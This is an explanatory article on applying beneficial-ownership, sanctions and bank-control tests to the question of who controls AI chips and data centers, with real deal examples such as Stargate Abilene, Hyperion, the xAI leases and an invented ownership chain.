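# Tracing who controls AI compute with beneficial-ownership and control tests

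## Why the legal owner of AI chips may not be the party that controls them

A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or other legal arrangement. The term comes from anti-money-laundering law, which distinguishes the beneficial owner from the legal owner, the person or company that holds title to an asset. The two are often the same person, but they differ when somebody owns an asset through a company or a chain of companies. Beneficial-ownership rules exist so that banks and investigators can identify the beneficial owner in such cases.

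A similar gap between legal ownership and control has opened in the market for compute, the computing capacity companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. Whoever can direct enough of these chips can build the most capable AI systems, unless someone else can switch the chips off. A bill of sale identifies only the legal owner, which for a large AI data center may be a company that exists only to hold the hardware and the debt.

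### The layers of a large AI data center

Different firms can own an AI data center's land and building, supply its power, own its chips, and run its machines day to day. A compute provider sells or rents the capacity, usually as a cloud service, to an AI developer, which uses it to train models or answer its customers' requests. Lenders finance several of these parts at once. One firm can fill most of these roles, but at least six firms share them at the flagship site of OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas.

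Tracing the AI chips at the Abilene campus by legal title alone would lead to Oracle, although OpenAI uses them. The developer Crusoe is building the campus in a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to the property news site Bisnow. JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion of the money, TechSpot reports. The technology writer M.G. Siegler writes that Oracle took a 15-year lease on the site, paid for its Nvidia chips and rents them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user, and notes that Oracle does not operate the facility. It puts the site's capacity in November 2026 at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as multiples of one Nvidia H100.

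Title is legal ownership of an asset, which a seller transfers to a buyer. A lease lets another party use the asset for a fixed time in return for rent, while the owner keeps title. Under colocation, a customer keeps its own machines in another company's building and pays for space, power and cooling. A special purpose vehicle is a company that exists only to hold particular assets and the debt that pays for them.

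Meta (2025) announced a joint venture that owns its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. Meta manages the property and leases the whole campus for four years, with options to extend. It has also promised the venture a capped payment if Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operations and certain conditions hold. The arrangement keeps $27 billion of debt off Meta's balance sheet (Fortune, 2025). Meta's list of what the $27 billion pays for covers buildings, power, cooling and connectivity, but not chips.

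In other deals, the vehicle owns the chips themselves. Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026) describes how a fund of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners spent $5.4 billion on Nvidia chips and other equipment to lease to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the asset manager State Street, a new special purpose vehicle buys the chips directly from the manufacturer, using $3.5 billion of debt led by Apollo and $1.9 billion of equity led by Valor. The five-year lease is "triple-net", meaning xAI also pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep. SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI, guarantees the lease. Nvidia is an investor in the fund, so it holds an indirect stake in the vehicle that bought its chips.

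Deals that separate legal ownership of AI chips from control over them are growing. On December 4, 2026, SpaceX disclosed a lease under which an entity managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment. SpaceX chooses the data centers and can buy the equipment for a nominal sum when the lease ends. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reasonably calls this ownership in instalments. Amazon has explored selling chips it already has and leasing them back, according to a report relayed in *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* (Deutscher, 2026). *Amazon отдаст инвесторам ИИ-чипы на $8 млрд и тут же арендует их* (ServerNews, 2026) adds that a special purpose vehicle would take them over. The chips would presumably stay where they are and do the same work under a new legal owner.

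### The power to use compute and the power to withhold it

Control over compute can mean deciding which jobs run on the chips or being able to cut off someone's access. A company that owns and runs everything itself has both powers, but contracts can divide them between different parties.

This has happened at Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that Musk's company built to train its Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give the AI developer Anthropic the site's entire capacity, over 220,000 Nvidia chips according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic uses the chips, but SpaceX can end the arrangement, with a notice period that has differed between documents. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), let either side leave on 90 days' notice. Musk then described a 180-day lease, with the 90-day right starting only after that, and wrote that if compute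 got very tight "we might need it back at some point", as reported in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. By October the terms had changed again, and Anthropic's own prospectus allowed no notice before January 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Legal ownership of the chips may not have changed over those five months, but the earliest date SpaceX could take them back moved by several months.

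Musk has also claimed a broader right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The press release contained no such clause, and it is unclear whether the contract does (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). A threat outside the contract may still worry a customer with no other supplier, but it is much harder to test for than a notice period.

Lenders can gain control of AI chips when a borrower defaults. McNulty (2026) writes in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that, under a $5 billion loan from June 2025, xAI's lenders may take over Colossus after a default and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. McNulty wonders whether they would want to. Data center GPUs fail at a rate of roughly 9% a year, and a cluster's value depends heavily on the team that knows its quirks. A lender with a legal right to the machines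 might be unable to run them without the operator it had displaced.

Governments can also claim authority over a data center based on its location or the nationality of the company that runs it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied 775 data center projects outside the United States. They found that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value, but could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They warn against treating the US share as control, because a government's ability to act on a legal claim and restrict the use of the machines depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing treaties.

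### Where the idea of a beneficial owner came from

An official who takes bribes and wants a flat in a foreign capital can set up company A in one country, have company A set up company B in another, and have company B buy the flat. The land register then correctly lists company B as the owner but does not identify the official.

Anti-money-laundering law developed the concept of beneficial ownership for cases where the legal owner may not be the party in control. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* notes that business needs companies and trusts, but that complicated structures of them let criminals hide assets and move them into the financial system. Investigators therefore try to identify the ultimate "natural person" (a human being, in legal terms) who exercises influence over the entity. They often start with shareholdings, commonly using a threshold of about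 25%, but someone who directs a company without owning much of it also counts, because the test is influence.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the standards in this field, tightened them in 2022. Countries must now ensure that their authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners, through a beneficial ownership register or something equally efficient. *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) reports that, in FATF's country reviews, countries that combined several sources, such as companies' own statements and public registries, prevented misuse better than those that relied on one.

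### What changes when the worry is concentrated power

The developer, chip owner, user and main backers at Abilene are all publicly known, but each holds only part of what an ordinary owner would have. Shell-company investigations start from the suspicion that someone is hiding, and a method for uncovering a concealed name gives no obvious way to choose among known ones.

Financial benefit is also a weaker sign of control for AI chips than for shell companies. The police care who is behind a shell company largely because that person receives the proceeds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the Hyperion bonds, Fortune reports, and will earn interest on them, but the bonds give it no say over which models Meta trains there. If the concern is who could use or withhold large amounts of computing power, a customer with no shares may matter far more than the party that collects most of the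 income.

Anti-money-laundering rules apply to shell companies of any size, but judging whether power over AI is becoming concentrated requires adding up the chips each party controls across many legal vehicles and sites. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* credits Google with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, and any such share depends on who counts as the holder. An investigator can name four beneficial owners of one company without causing a problem, but an analyst who names both Oracle and OpenAI as controllers of Abilene counts the same million H100-equivalents twice in the world total.

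It isn't clear that the trace should always end with a person. If one person dominates a company, as Musk does SpaceX, that person is surely part of the answer. But when a company has millions of small shareholders, none of them can cut off a customer, while the management can, so the useful answer may be the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the corporate group.

### How far the idea has got

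No law appears to define a beneficial owner of compute as of December 2026, though some rules and proposals borrow parts of the concept. US export rules for AI chips look no further than the ultimate parent company. AI policy researchers have also taken an interest in know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a supplier to establish who a customer is and who is behind it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) takes banking as a model and proposes that compute providers verify their customers' identities, keep records of their usage and restrict access for customers who break the rules. The scheme would also cover a technology company's own use of compute, even if the company labels that use "internal". It relies on providers' power to withhold compute, which is also the reason to watch the providers themselves. The scheme would identify the people behind a customer,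 but they may not be the people behind the chips.

Other proposals start with the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments track AI chips and require large compute providers to report where their AI data centers are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) deliberately separates legal ownership from control. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, but would have to house them in monitored facilities.

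Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* aims to describe which companies control the world's AI compute, and it is the closest thing to a working list. It attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria" and assigns rented capacity to the cloud company, although most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. This is a sensible shortcut for a broad picture of the market, but it leaves open what the strict criteria would be.

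### An invented example

The following hypothetical case uses the 80/20 split and the end-of-lease guarantee from Hyperion. The vehicle holds the chips, as in Valor's deal, and the other details are simplified.

- Vehicle V holds 100,000 AI chips at a single site.
- Fund F owns 80% of V, and cloud company C owns the other 20%.
- Person P owns 40% of F and person R owns 30%. Person Q owns 60% of C.
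- C leases the site from V, chips included, and runs it for 15 years. C also guarantees part of its value at the end.
- C sells 90% of the capacity to AI developer D for five years, and C owns 20% of D.

Other investors hold the remaining shares in F, C and D. The 15-year term is long for chips, since both SpaceX leases run for about five years, but using a single lease keeps the example simple.

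V has title to the 100,000 chips, but other parties may control them. F has four-fifths of the votes in V if votes are proportional to shares, and P is F's largest investor, though it doesn't hold a majority. C owns only a fifth of V, but its staff run the machines and it carries part of the risk that the site loses value. Q holds a majority of C. D owns no part of V but decides what runs on nine-tenths of the capacity. C is both D's supplier and one of its shareholders. When D's contract ends after five years, C will still have ten years left on its lease and can sell the capacity to someone else.

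## Tracing ownership through companies to people

Anti-money-laundering law has standard ways of deciding which of P, Q and R counts as a beneficial owner of vehicle V. Most of them derive from FATF's definition, which covers ultimate owners and controllers, as well as anyone on whose behalf someone else carries out a transaction. A company can have several beneficial owners at once, but they must all be individual people.

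A bank that follows FATF's standard first looks for anyone with a controlling ownership interest, usually using a percentage threshold. If it finds nobody, or doubts that the owners it has found really control the company, it looks for people who exercise control by other means. If it finds nobody that way either, it records a senior manager. A bank that finds a 30% shareholder may therefore stop there, even when somebody with no shares controls the company.

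The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) drops the fixed order for checking ownership and control. Anyone with an ownership interest in a company is a beneficial owner, and so is anyone who controls it, through shares or by other means. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that a company that has found a large shareholder must still check whether someone else is in control. The regulation applies from July 10, 2027. According to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, the regulation replaces formulas that differed between member states.

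### Multiplying along the chain

An ownership interest means 25% or more of a company's shares, voting rights or other ownership interests, including rights to its profits. When a person owns a company through other companies, European Union rules require multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results. In an example from Hogan Lovells, someone who holds 15% through one chain and 15% through another has 30% in total, which meets the threshold.

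P owns 40% of fund F, which owns 80% of V, so P has 32% of V and is a beneficial owner. By the same calculation, R has 24%, one point short of the 25% threshold. Q owns 60% of cloud company C, which owns 20% of V, so Q has 12%. If Q also bought 20% of F, that would add 16 points and bring Q's total to 28%, enough to make Q a beneficial owner.

Multiplying percentage stakes along the chain is a good measure of someone's share of dividends but a poor measure of their voting power. F's 80% lets it outvote C on every ordinary question, so anyone with influence over F has influence over all of V. The regulation therefore separately defines control through ownership as 50% plus one of the shares or votes, and a tracer has to check for it at each level. F controls V, and Q controls C. Nobody controls F through shares, because P has 40% and R has 30%.

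Article 54 covers chains that combine control at one level with a smaller ownership interest at another. V's chain does this, since F controls V while P and R each own more than a quarter of F. Under Article 54(b), people with an ownership interest in the company that controls V are beneficial owners of V, so R qualifies by owning 30% of F. Ownership percentages are multiplied along the chain "unless Article 54 applies", so the 24% that multiplication gives for R's share of V doesn't exclude R.

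Someone can therefore be a beneficial owner of the company at the bottom of the chain with far less than 25% of it. If F held barely more than half of V, anyone with a quarter of F would be a beneficial owner of V with about 12.5% of its economic value. The European Union text allows the Commission to issue guidelines with worked cases, which could still change how a chain like this one is interpreted.

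Q still does not qualify as a beneficial owner. Article 54(a) covers people who control a company that has a direct ownership interest in V. Q controls C, but C holds only 20% of V, which is below the 25% threshold. If C held 25%, Q would become a beneficial owner while holding only 15% of V, less than R holds now.

| Person | Share of V by multiplication | 25% ownership test | Mixed-chain rule (Article 54) |
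|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% × 80% = 32% | Qualifies | Qualifies, with 40% of F |
| R | 30% × 80% = 24% | Fails | Qualifies, with 30% of F |
| Q | 60% × 20% = 12% | Fails | Fails, because C has under 25% of V |

A lower threshold could change Q's result. By July 2029 the Commission must assess whether some kinds of company carry enough money-laundering risk to justify a lower threshold, normally of no more than 15%. At 15%, C's stake in V would count as an ownership interest, and Q would presumably qualify through Article 54(a). But the European Union can lower the threshold only because of money laundering or terrorist financing, so concern that too few people control AI chips wouldn't be a ground for doing so.

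The example also assumes that investors in F cast F's votes. In many private funds, the manager casts them and the investors have little say. Article 61 has a separate rule for collective investment funds, which covers anyone who holds 25% of the units or can define or influence the fund's investment policy. If F is such a fund, a manager with no money in it could join P and R on the list. At Hyperion, where funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture, the rule would cover decision-makers at Blue Owl as well as any very large investor.

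### Control by other means

The European Union defines control of a company by means other than share ownership as the ability to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions within it. This covers anyone who can appoint or remove most of the board, has relevant veto rights attached to shares, or can decide how the company distributes its profit. Other evidence of control can include family ties, nominees who hold shares or board seats on someone else's instructions, and formal or informal agreements with the owners or the company.

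C's 15-year lease is an agreement with V itself, but it is arguable whether the lease gives C control of V and so makes Q a beneficial owner. V exists only to hold the chips, and it has few decisions left to make once it has signed the lease. But the definition concerns decisions within the legal entity, and a tenant who decides what happens inside a building doesn't decide whether the landlord sells it, borrows against it or pays a dividend. Q's position probably depends on V's shareholder agreement. If C can veto new debt or a sale of the chips, there is a good case that Q is a beneficial owner. If C has only the lease and a fifth of the votes, Q probably isn't one, even though C's staff could switch off the whole site.

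The US Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, uses a looser idea called substantial control. It defines a beneficial owner as any individual who directly or indirectly exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it (Dorsey, 2022). Senior officers have substantial control by virtue of their jobs. So do people with authority to appoint or remove a senior officer or a majority of the board, and people who direct, determine or substantially influence important decisions (*Corporate Transparency Act identification of individuals who exercise substantial control over reporting companies*, 2023). The regulation's examples of important decisions include leasing out the company's principal assets, taking on significant debt and ending major contracts, which are nearly all the decisions V has to make.

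Q has a better chance of qualifying under the American definition, because influence over a decision is easier to establish than the power to impose one. Even under that definition, a supplier doesn't gain substantial control merely because a company depends on it. Money Laundering News' *Second Post in a Two-Post Series on the CTA Implementing Regulations* quotes the view of FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible for the Act's reporting scheme, which did not expect ordinary arm's-length advisers to qualify, since the company's own officers still make the decisions. A contractor who ran V's machines for a fee could make the same argument, but it would be harder for C to make because C is V's tenant, shareholder and guarantor.

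The definition now has little practical use for American vehicles, because FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting in August 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes. A separate rule for banks' corporate customers, published in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, counts each individual with 25% or more of the equity, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running the customer. V's bank would record P and one executive. R would again be one percentage point below the threshold, and the bank would record Q only if V chose Q as its executive.

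None of these tests leads from V to AI developer D, whose contract is with C. Identifying the people behind nine-tenths of the site's workload means starting again from D and tracing its shareholders. This is a basic limit on using beneficial-ownership rules for compute, because they start from a named company and someone must already have decided which company to trace.

### Adding up sanctioned owners

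US sanctions law calculates ownership differently. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people whose property Americans must freeze, or "block". Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, described in Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a company is also blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed.

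In August 2014, OFAC reversed its earlier guidance and began adding blocked owners' stakes together. In its example, a company is blocked if two blocked people each own 25% of it. OFAC combines their stakes even if they have no connection to each other or were sanctioned under different programs, as Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* notes.

Suppose OFAC sanctions P alone. P's 40% stake is too small to block F, so V is unaffected. If OFAC sanctions R as well, they together own 70% of F, so F becomes blocked. F owns 80% of V, so V becomes blocked too, and so would any company that V owned half of. American banks and suppliers would need OFAC's permission to deal with any of them.

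Multiplying would have given the same answer here, since P and R have 56% of V between them. The methods would give different answers if F owned only 60% of V. The multiplied share would then be 42%, but V would still be blocked, because a blocked company's whole stake counts. If blocked owners hold less than 50% of a company, none of its stake counts. If OFAC sanctioned P and Q instead, C would become blocked and its 20% of V would count in full, but F's 80% would not count, so the rule would not block V.

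The site might still stop working, because blocking C would prevent American customers from buying its capacity and American suppliers from selling it parts. V, the legal owner of the chips, would not be sanctioned. Q's control of C is easy to establish under the 50 Percent Rule, but the rule does not extend that control through a lease. The Commerce Department adopted the same 50% approach for its Affiliates Rule on exports.

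The rule can also miss an owner who holds assets through a trust if it is applied mechanically. In 2017 and 2018, IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, took commitments of $50 million from a British Virgin Islands company for a fund that buys, builds and runs data centers. A Delaware family trust of the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov ultimately owned that company. After OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018, IPI's lawyers advised that IPI had no duty to freeze the company's account, because Kerimov did not formally own half of the company. IPI hadn't told the lawyers that one of its senior people had discussed investments with Kerimov at his estate in Nice.

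OFAC (2025) counted 51 apparent violations over the next four years, including 20 distributions of profit, and IPI paid about $11.5 million to settle. In OFAC's view, the firm knew where the money came from and should have known that Kerimov made the investment decisions. The case is good evidence that ownership percentages can mislead. It is much weaker evidence about control of compute, because OFAC did not allege that Kerimov had any influence over the data centers or their tenants. Sanctions law aims to cut a person off from property of any kind, including a passive share of profits.

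OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026) covers transfers that exist only on paper. In one example, an oligarch moved a private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. The guidance recommends looking at the totality of the circumstances. Its warning signs include a price below market value, a transfer to relatives, and the old owner's continued involvement in using or managing the property.

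Continued use after a sale would be an unreliable warning sign in the compute market. A company that sells its chips and leases them back intends from the outset to keep using them, and the deal may be open, fairly priced and made with an unrelated buyer. Continued use is then still evidence of control, but not of deceit. Davis Polk (2026) objects more broadly that the guidance offers no limiting principle to stop the exception from swallowing the 50 Percent Rule. Jenner & Block is less critical and reads the rule as a floor for investigation. Anyone adding up compute by owner would face the same trade-off between consistency and detail, because analysts can apply a percentage test uniformly across thousands of companies, while a test of all the circumstances requires a file like the one OFAC had on IPI.

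### Founders and dispersed shareholders

Meta is an easy case. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes in 2025 with about 14% of the shares, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. Under the EU rule, a person can have an ownership interest through either shares or votes, and a majority of votes is control, so Zuckerberg's votes give him both. He would not qualify under a calculation based only on who receives the profits.

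Alphabet, Google's parent, is closer to the 25% threshold. In 2025 Larry Page held a little over a quarter of the votes and Sergey Brin very close to a quarter, also through ten-vote shares. Each counts as a beneficial owner only while he holds at least 25%, so Brin could stop counting as one if he gave enough shares to charity. Together they had just over half the votes. Article 53 treats a majority of votes as control, whether one person holds it or people acting in concert share it, so the two founders control the company only while they vote together.

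Microsoft has no beneficial owner on any percentage test. Its largest shareholders in 2025 were fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which each held less than a tenth of the shares on behalf of millions of savers. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned roughly a tenth of its shares and chaired its board. This gave him influence, but he couldn't impose a decision that other shareholders opposed.

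### Foundations, trusts and a state fund

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use compute that other companies own, so tracing who uses those companies' compute leads to both. Each has given part of the power over its board to a body with no ordinary owners.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the operating company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft had a slightly larger stake but no such right. Power over the board is a more durable basis for finding that the foundation has control, because selling new shares to investors can reduce its stake below 25% without affecting its right to appoint and remove directors.

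A foundation has no shareholders to trace, so European Union rules identify its beneficial owners by role. They are its founders, the members of its management and supervisory bodies, its beneficiaries, and anyone else who controls it. If the foundation has an ownership interest in a company or controls it, these people are also the company's beneficial owners. Under these rules, OpenAI's beneficial owners would include the directors of its foundation, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They might also include Elon Musk, who co-founded the nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and now runs a competitor.

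Musk's name on such a list would not show who controls OpenAI today. Sanctions cases help explain why founders are listed. The Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin, for instance, moved a Cypriot company into four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his minor children, and OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest in them. It is also uncertain whether an American nonprofit would count as a foundation for this purpose. The rule covers entities similar to a trust, and member states have until October 2027 to submit their lists of such entities.

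In 2023, Anthropic said that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, would elect a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. Under Article 53, the right to appoint most of a board counts as control. By that test, the trust gains control on the day it gains the right to elect a majority of directors, even though no shares change hands.

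For a trust, the European Union's list of beneficial owners includes the settlors who set it up, the trustees, any protectors, the beneficiaries, and anyone else with ultimate control. For Anthropic's trust, the trustees are the useful names, because the trust exists for the long-term benefit of humanity and its beneficiaries would be everyone. If Anthropic counts as the settlor, tracing the trust's owners leads back to Anthropic's own, because the list also includes the settlor's beneficial owners. The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and a list of trustees would leave those shareholders out.

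Tracing the ownership of a state-owned company leads to an officeholder rather than a wealthy owner. Humain, a Saudi company that buys Nvidia chips for data centers in the kingdom, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. No individual owns a quarter of Humain, but Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both it and the fund, and he would be hard to exclude under any test of control by means other than ownership. The European Union exempts bodies governed by public law, but that category is for public bodies without a commercial character, so a company that sells computing capacity would have trouble qualifying.

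### When no person qualifies

A company like Microsoft can apply every test and find no beneficial owner. Under the European Union rules, it must then state that it has none or could not determine one, and justify the statement. It must also give the details of all its senior managing officials, meaning the executive members of the board and the people responsible for day-to-day management. At Microsoft these would include the chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to the regulation's preamble, such managers "are not the beneficial owners". Under the American definition, Nadella is a beneficial owner, because a senior officer has substantial control whoever the shareholders are.

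Anti-money-laundering checks name a manager only as a last resort, because a salaried executive is seldom the person whose money is moving. Naming managers may still be the best way to identify who controls compute, since Satya Nadella and his colleagues at Microsoft can decide which AI developers get capacity and which have to wait.

Many listed companies are exempt from beneficial-ownership reporting, usually because securities law already makes large shareholders disclose their stakes. The Corporate Transparency Act exempted companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, as well as most firms with more than 20 full-time US employees and $5 million in US revenue. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would all have been exempt before 2026. A special purpose vehicle with no staff, owned partly by a fund, was much more likely to have to report. The end of US reporting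 therefore removes the most information about vehicles like this, which securities filings cover least.

The European Union exemption is narrower. A listed company qualifies only if a natural person with the voting rights has exclusive control and no other legal entity or arrangement is part of its ownership or control structure. Meta might not qualify, even with one dominant shareholder, because Zuckerberg holds much of his stock through trusts and companies.

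Companies from outside the EU have to register their beneficial owners only in certain situations. Buying real estate in the EU is one, so a foreign company that bought the land under a data center there would have to register. Buying a private yacht from a dealer for €7.5 million is another. But a foreign company could buy billions of euros' worth of AI chips and put them in someone else's building without that purchase requiring it to register, though a public contract or a higher-risk banking relationship might.

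### How much a name tells

Naming the people behind companies this large can look pointless, because the names are already public. Most readers already know that Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and an accurate entry for Microsoft would say that it has no beneficial owner and then list executives from its website. A register of such entries also wouldn't show how much compute each company has, since Zuckerberg's entry would be the same whether Meta had a thousand chips or a million.

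Beneficial-ownership and control tests distinguish companies that look alike from outside. Meta's other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg even together, so Meta's promises about how it will use its compute ultimately depend on him. Microsoft's shareholders can replace the board, which can replace the chief executive. Google has a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and its two founders, who no longer run the company day to day, could have the final say in the largest decisions about it. A list of the largest chip owners doesn't include this information, which matters to anyone worried about concentrated power.

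The reply is weaker when a company has an influential shareholder with far less than a majority. Bezos owns about a tenth of Amazon and chairs its board. C owns a fifth of V, holds a long lease and employs the only staff who know how to run the site. A percentage threshold excludes both, and "control by other means" is too vague to settle either case without examining the whole relationship.

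## Finding control without majority ownership: the test from banking law

US banking law has a more detailed test for investors like C, which owns a fifth of V and also provides nearly all its income. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 puts any company that controls a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. These companies face examinations, capital requirements and limits on their other businesses, partly because Congress wanted to keep commercial companies from running banks. Investors therefore have good reason to acquire as much influence over a bank as they can without controlling it, and the Federal Reserve has spent decades deciding how much influence counts as control.

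### Three routes to control

Under the Act, one company controls another if it meets any of three conditions, which lawyers call prongs:

- It owns, controls or can vote at least 25% of any class of the other company's voting shares.
- It controls the election of a majority of the other company's directors.
- The Federal Reserve finds, after notice and the chance of a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over the other company's management or policies.

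The original Act had only the tests for shares and directors. Congress added the controlling influence test in 1970 because an investor could stay just below both limits and still direct a bank. The Federal Reserve Board's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), which contains the current rule, explains that an investor can have a controlling influence that falls well short of complete domination, even if it can't determine the outcome of a significant decision. The Board quotes a 1997 appeals court ruling that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

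### The 2020 rule

For years, an investor with 12% of a bank had few published standards for judging whether it controlled the bank. Federal Reserve staff settled most cases privately, according to Mayer Brown's *US Federal Reserve Board Approves Final Rule Significantly Revising Control Rules* (2020). The 2020 rule sets out presumptions, which the Board will accept as true unless the investor produces good evidence against them. The more votes an investor has, the fewer other ties it can have to the bank before the Board presumes control.

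To avoid a presumption, an investor must stay within every limit in the column for its share of the votes:

| | Under 5% of votes | 5% to under 10% | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Can't control the election of a majority | Under a quarter of the board, with no power to make or block major decisions | Same, plus no more than a quarter of any committee that can bind the company, and no contest for a quarter of the board | Same as for 10% to 15%, and can't supply the chair |
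| Shared staff | No limit | At most one senior manager, who can't be the chief executive | Same | No senior managers |
| Contractual rights | No contract to manage the company | Same, plus no right that significantly restricts its major decisions | Same | Same |
| Business dealings | No limit | Under 10% of the company's annual revenue and of its expenses | Under 5% of each, on market terms | Under 2% of each, on market terms |

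Contractual rights that significantly restrict a company include vetoes over new lines of business, senior managers' pay, and the sale or lease of assets. A right to receive ordinary financial reports or to be consulted from time to time doesn't count. Many loan agreements contain such vetoes, so the Board doesn't presume control from them unless the lender also has at least 5% of the votes.

Other presumptions apply whatever the investor's share of the votes. The Board presumes control if an investor holds a third or more of a company's total equity, including nonvoting shares. Debt can count towards that third if it works like equity, for instance because it has an extremely long term and ranks behind other debt. The Board also presumes control if US accounting rules require the investor to consolidate the company in its own financial statements.

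The Board also presumes that a company controls another if it has a contract to manage the other's overall operations. The rule's examples include serving as a partnership's general partner, the partner that runs it. If fund F is a partnership and its manager is the general partner, the Board would presume that the manager controls F even if the manager had invested nothing in it.

An investor is presumed not to have control if it has under 10% of every class of voting shares and triggers none of the presumptions of control. If it has 10% to 25% and triggers none, there is no presumption either way. The Board can still find control on other facts, though it generally doesn't expect to do so without a presumption of control.

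To rebut a presumption of control, an investor has to show that it lacks a controlling influence despite the ties that triggered the presumption. The Board first sends the investor a preliminary finding and the facts behind it. The investor then has 30 days to offer a plan for ending the relationship, apply for permission to keep it, or contest the finding in writing. An investor that contests the finding describes all its ties to the company and supplies the agreements. The Board holds a hearing if important facts are in dispute, and then issues a final order.

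Mayer Brown reported in 2020 that the Board had issued no formal control determination since the 1980s. Investors and staff had negotiated instead, so there is little public evidence about what it takes to rebut a presumption.

The rule appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked for updates in February 2026, still contains the 2020 procedure. Later that year the Federal Reserve proposed changes to Regulation O, its separate rule on bank loans to insiders. According to Davis Polk, the proposal relies on the 2020 presumptions to decide which fund managers are passive, and the Board asked whether Regulation O should adopt the whole framework. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) extended the comment period to November 4.

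### Which company's dependence counts

The Board first proposed to measure business dealings against the accounts of both companies. A contract worth a tenth of the investor's revenue would have counted, even if it was trivial for the company receiving the investment. Commenters objected that a relationship gives an investor leverage only if the other company depends on it. The Board agreed and now measures the relationship only against the accounts of the company that the investor might control. An investor that depends on the relationship may want influence over the other company, but its dependence doesn't help it get that influence.

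The Board's approach suits cases where an AI developer buys most of its compute from one provider. If a developer spends 40% of its budget with a provider that holds 6% of the developer's votes, the approach would presume that the provider controls the developer, even if the contract is a small part of the provider's business.

But annual spending is a crude measure of dependence. A developer might easily replace a provider that receives 40% of its budget if the developer's software runs on anyone's chips and other providers have spare capacity, but be unable to replace one that receives 4% if that provider runs the only site large enough for its next training run. In a footnote, the Board reserved the power to act on relationships that are hard to replace and necessary for core functions, and those criteria may be more useful for compute than the percentages.

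### Rights over compute and their counterparts

The bank rule concerns influence over companies, so adapting it means asking which rights give a party influence over the chips themselves. Five seem to matter most:

| Right over compute | Closest counterpart in the bank rule | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| To set priorities among jobs | A contract to manage a company's overall operations | Partly. It covers running the company, and scheduling machines may be a small part of that |
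| To refuse or cut off service | Business dealings that make up a large part of the company's revenue or expenses | Partly. It measures money and ignores notice periods and alternatives |
| To enter the site | None | Not at all |
| To approve new customers | A right that significantly restricts the company's activities, held with 5% of the votes | Well |
| To take the economic benefit | A third of total equity | Well for profits, but it leaves out the benefit of using the chips |

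Commenters on the 2020 rule wanted the Board to drop the percentages and presume control only when an investor threatened to end or change a business relationship in order to influence the company. The Board declined because this would have made the rule more complex, but it accepted that such threats could be relevant evidence. A test based on threats would also have missed cases where no threat is needed, since a developer that knows its provider could leave it without chips may do what the provider wants without being asked.

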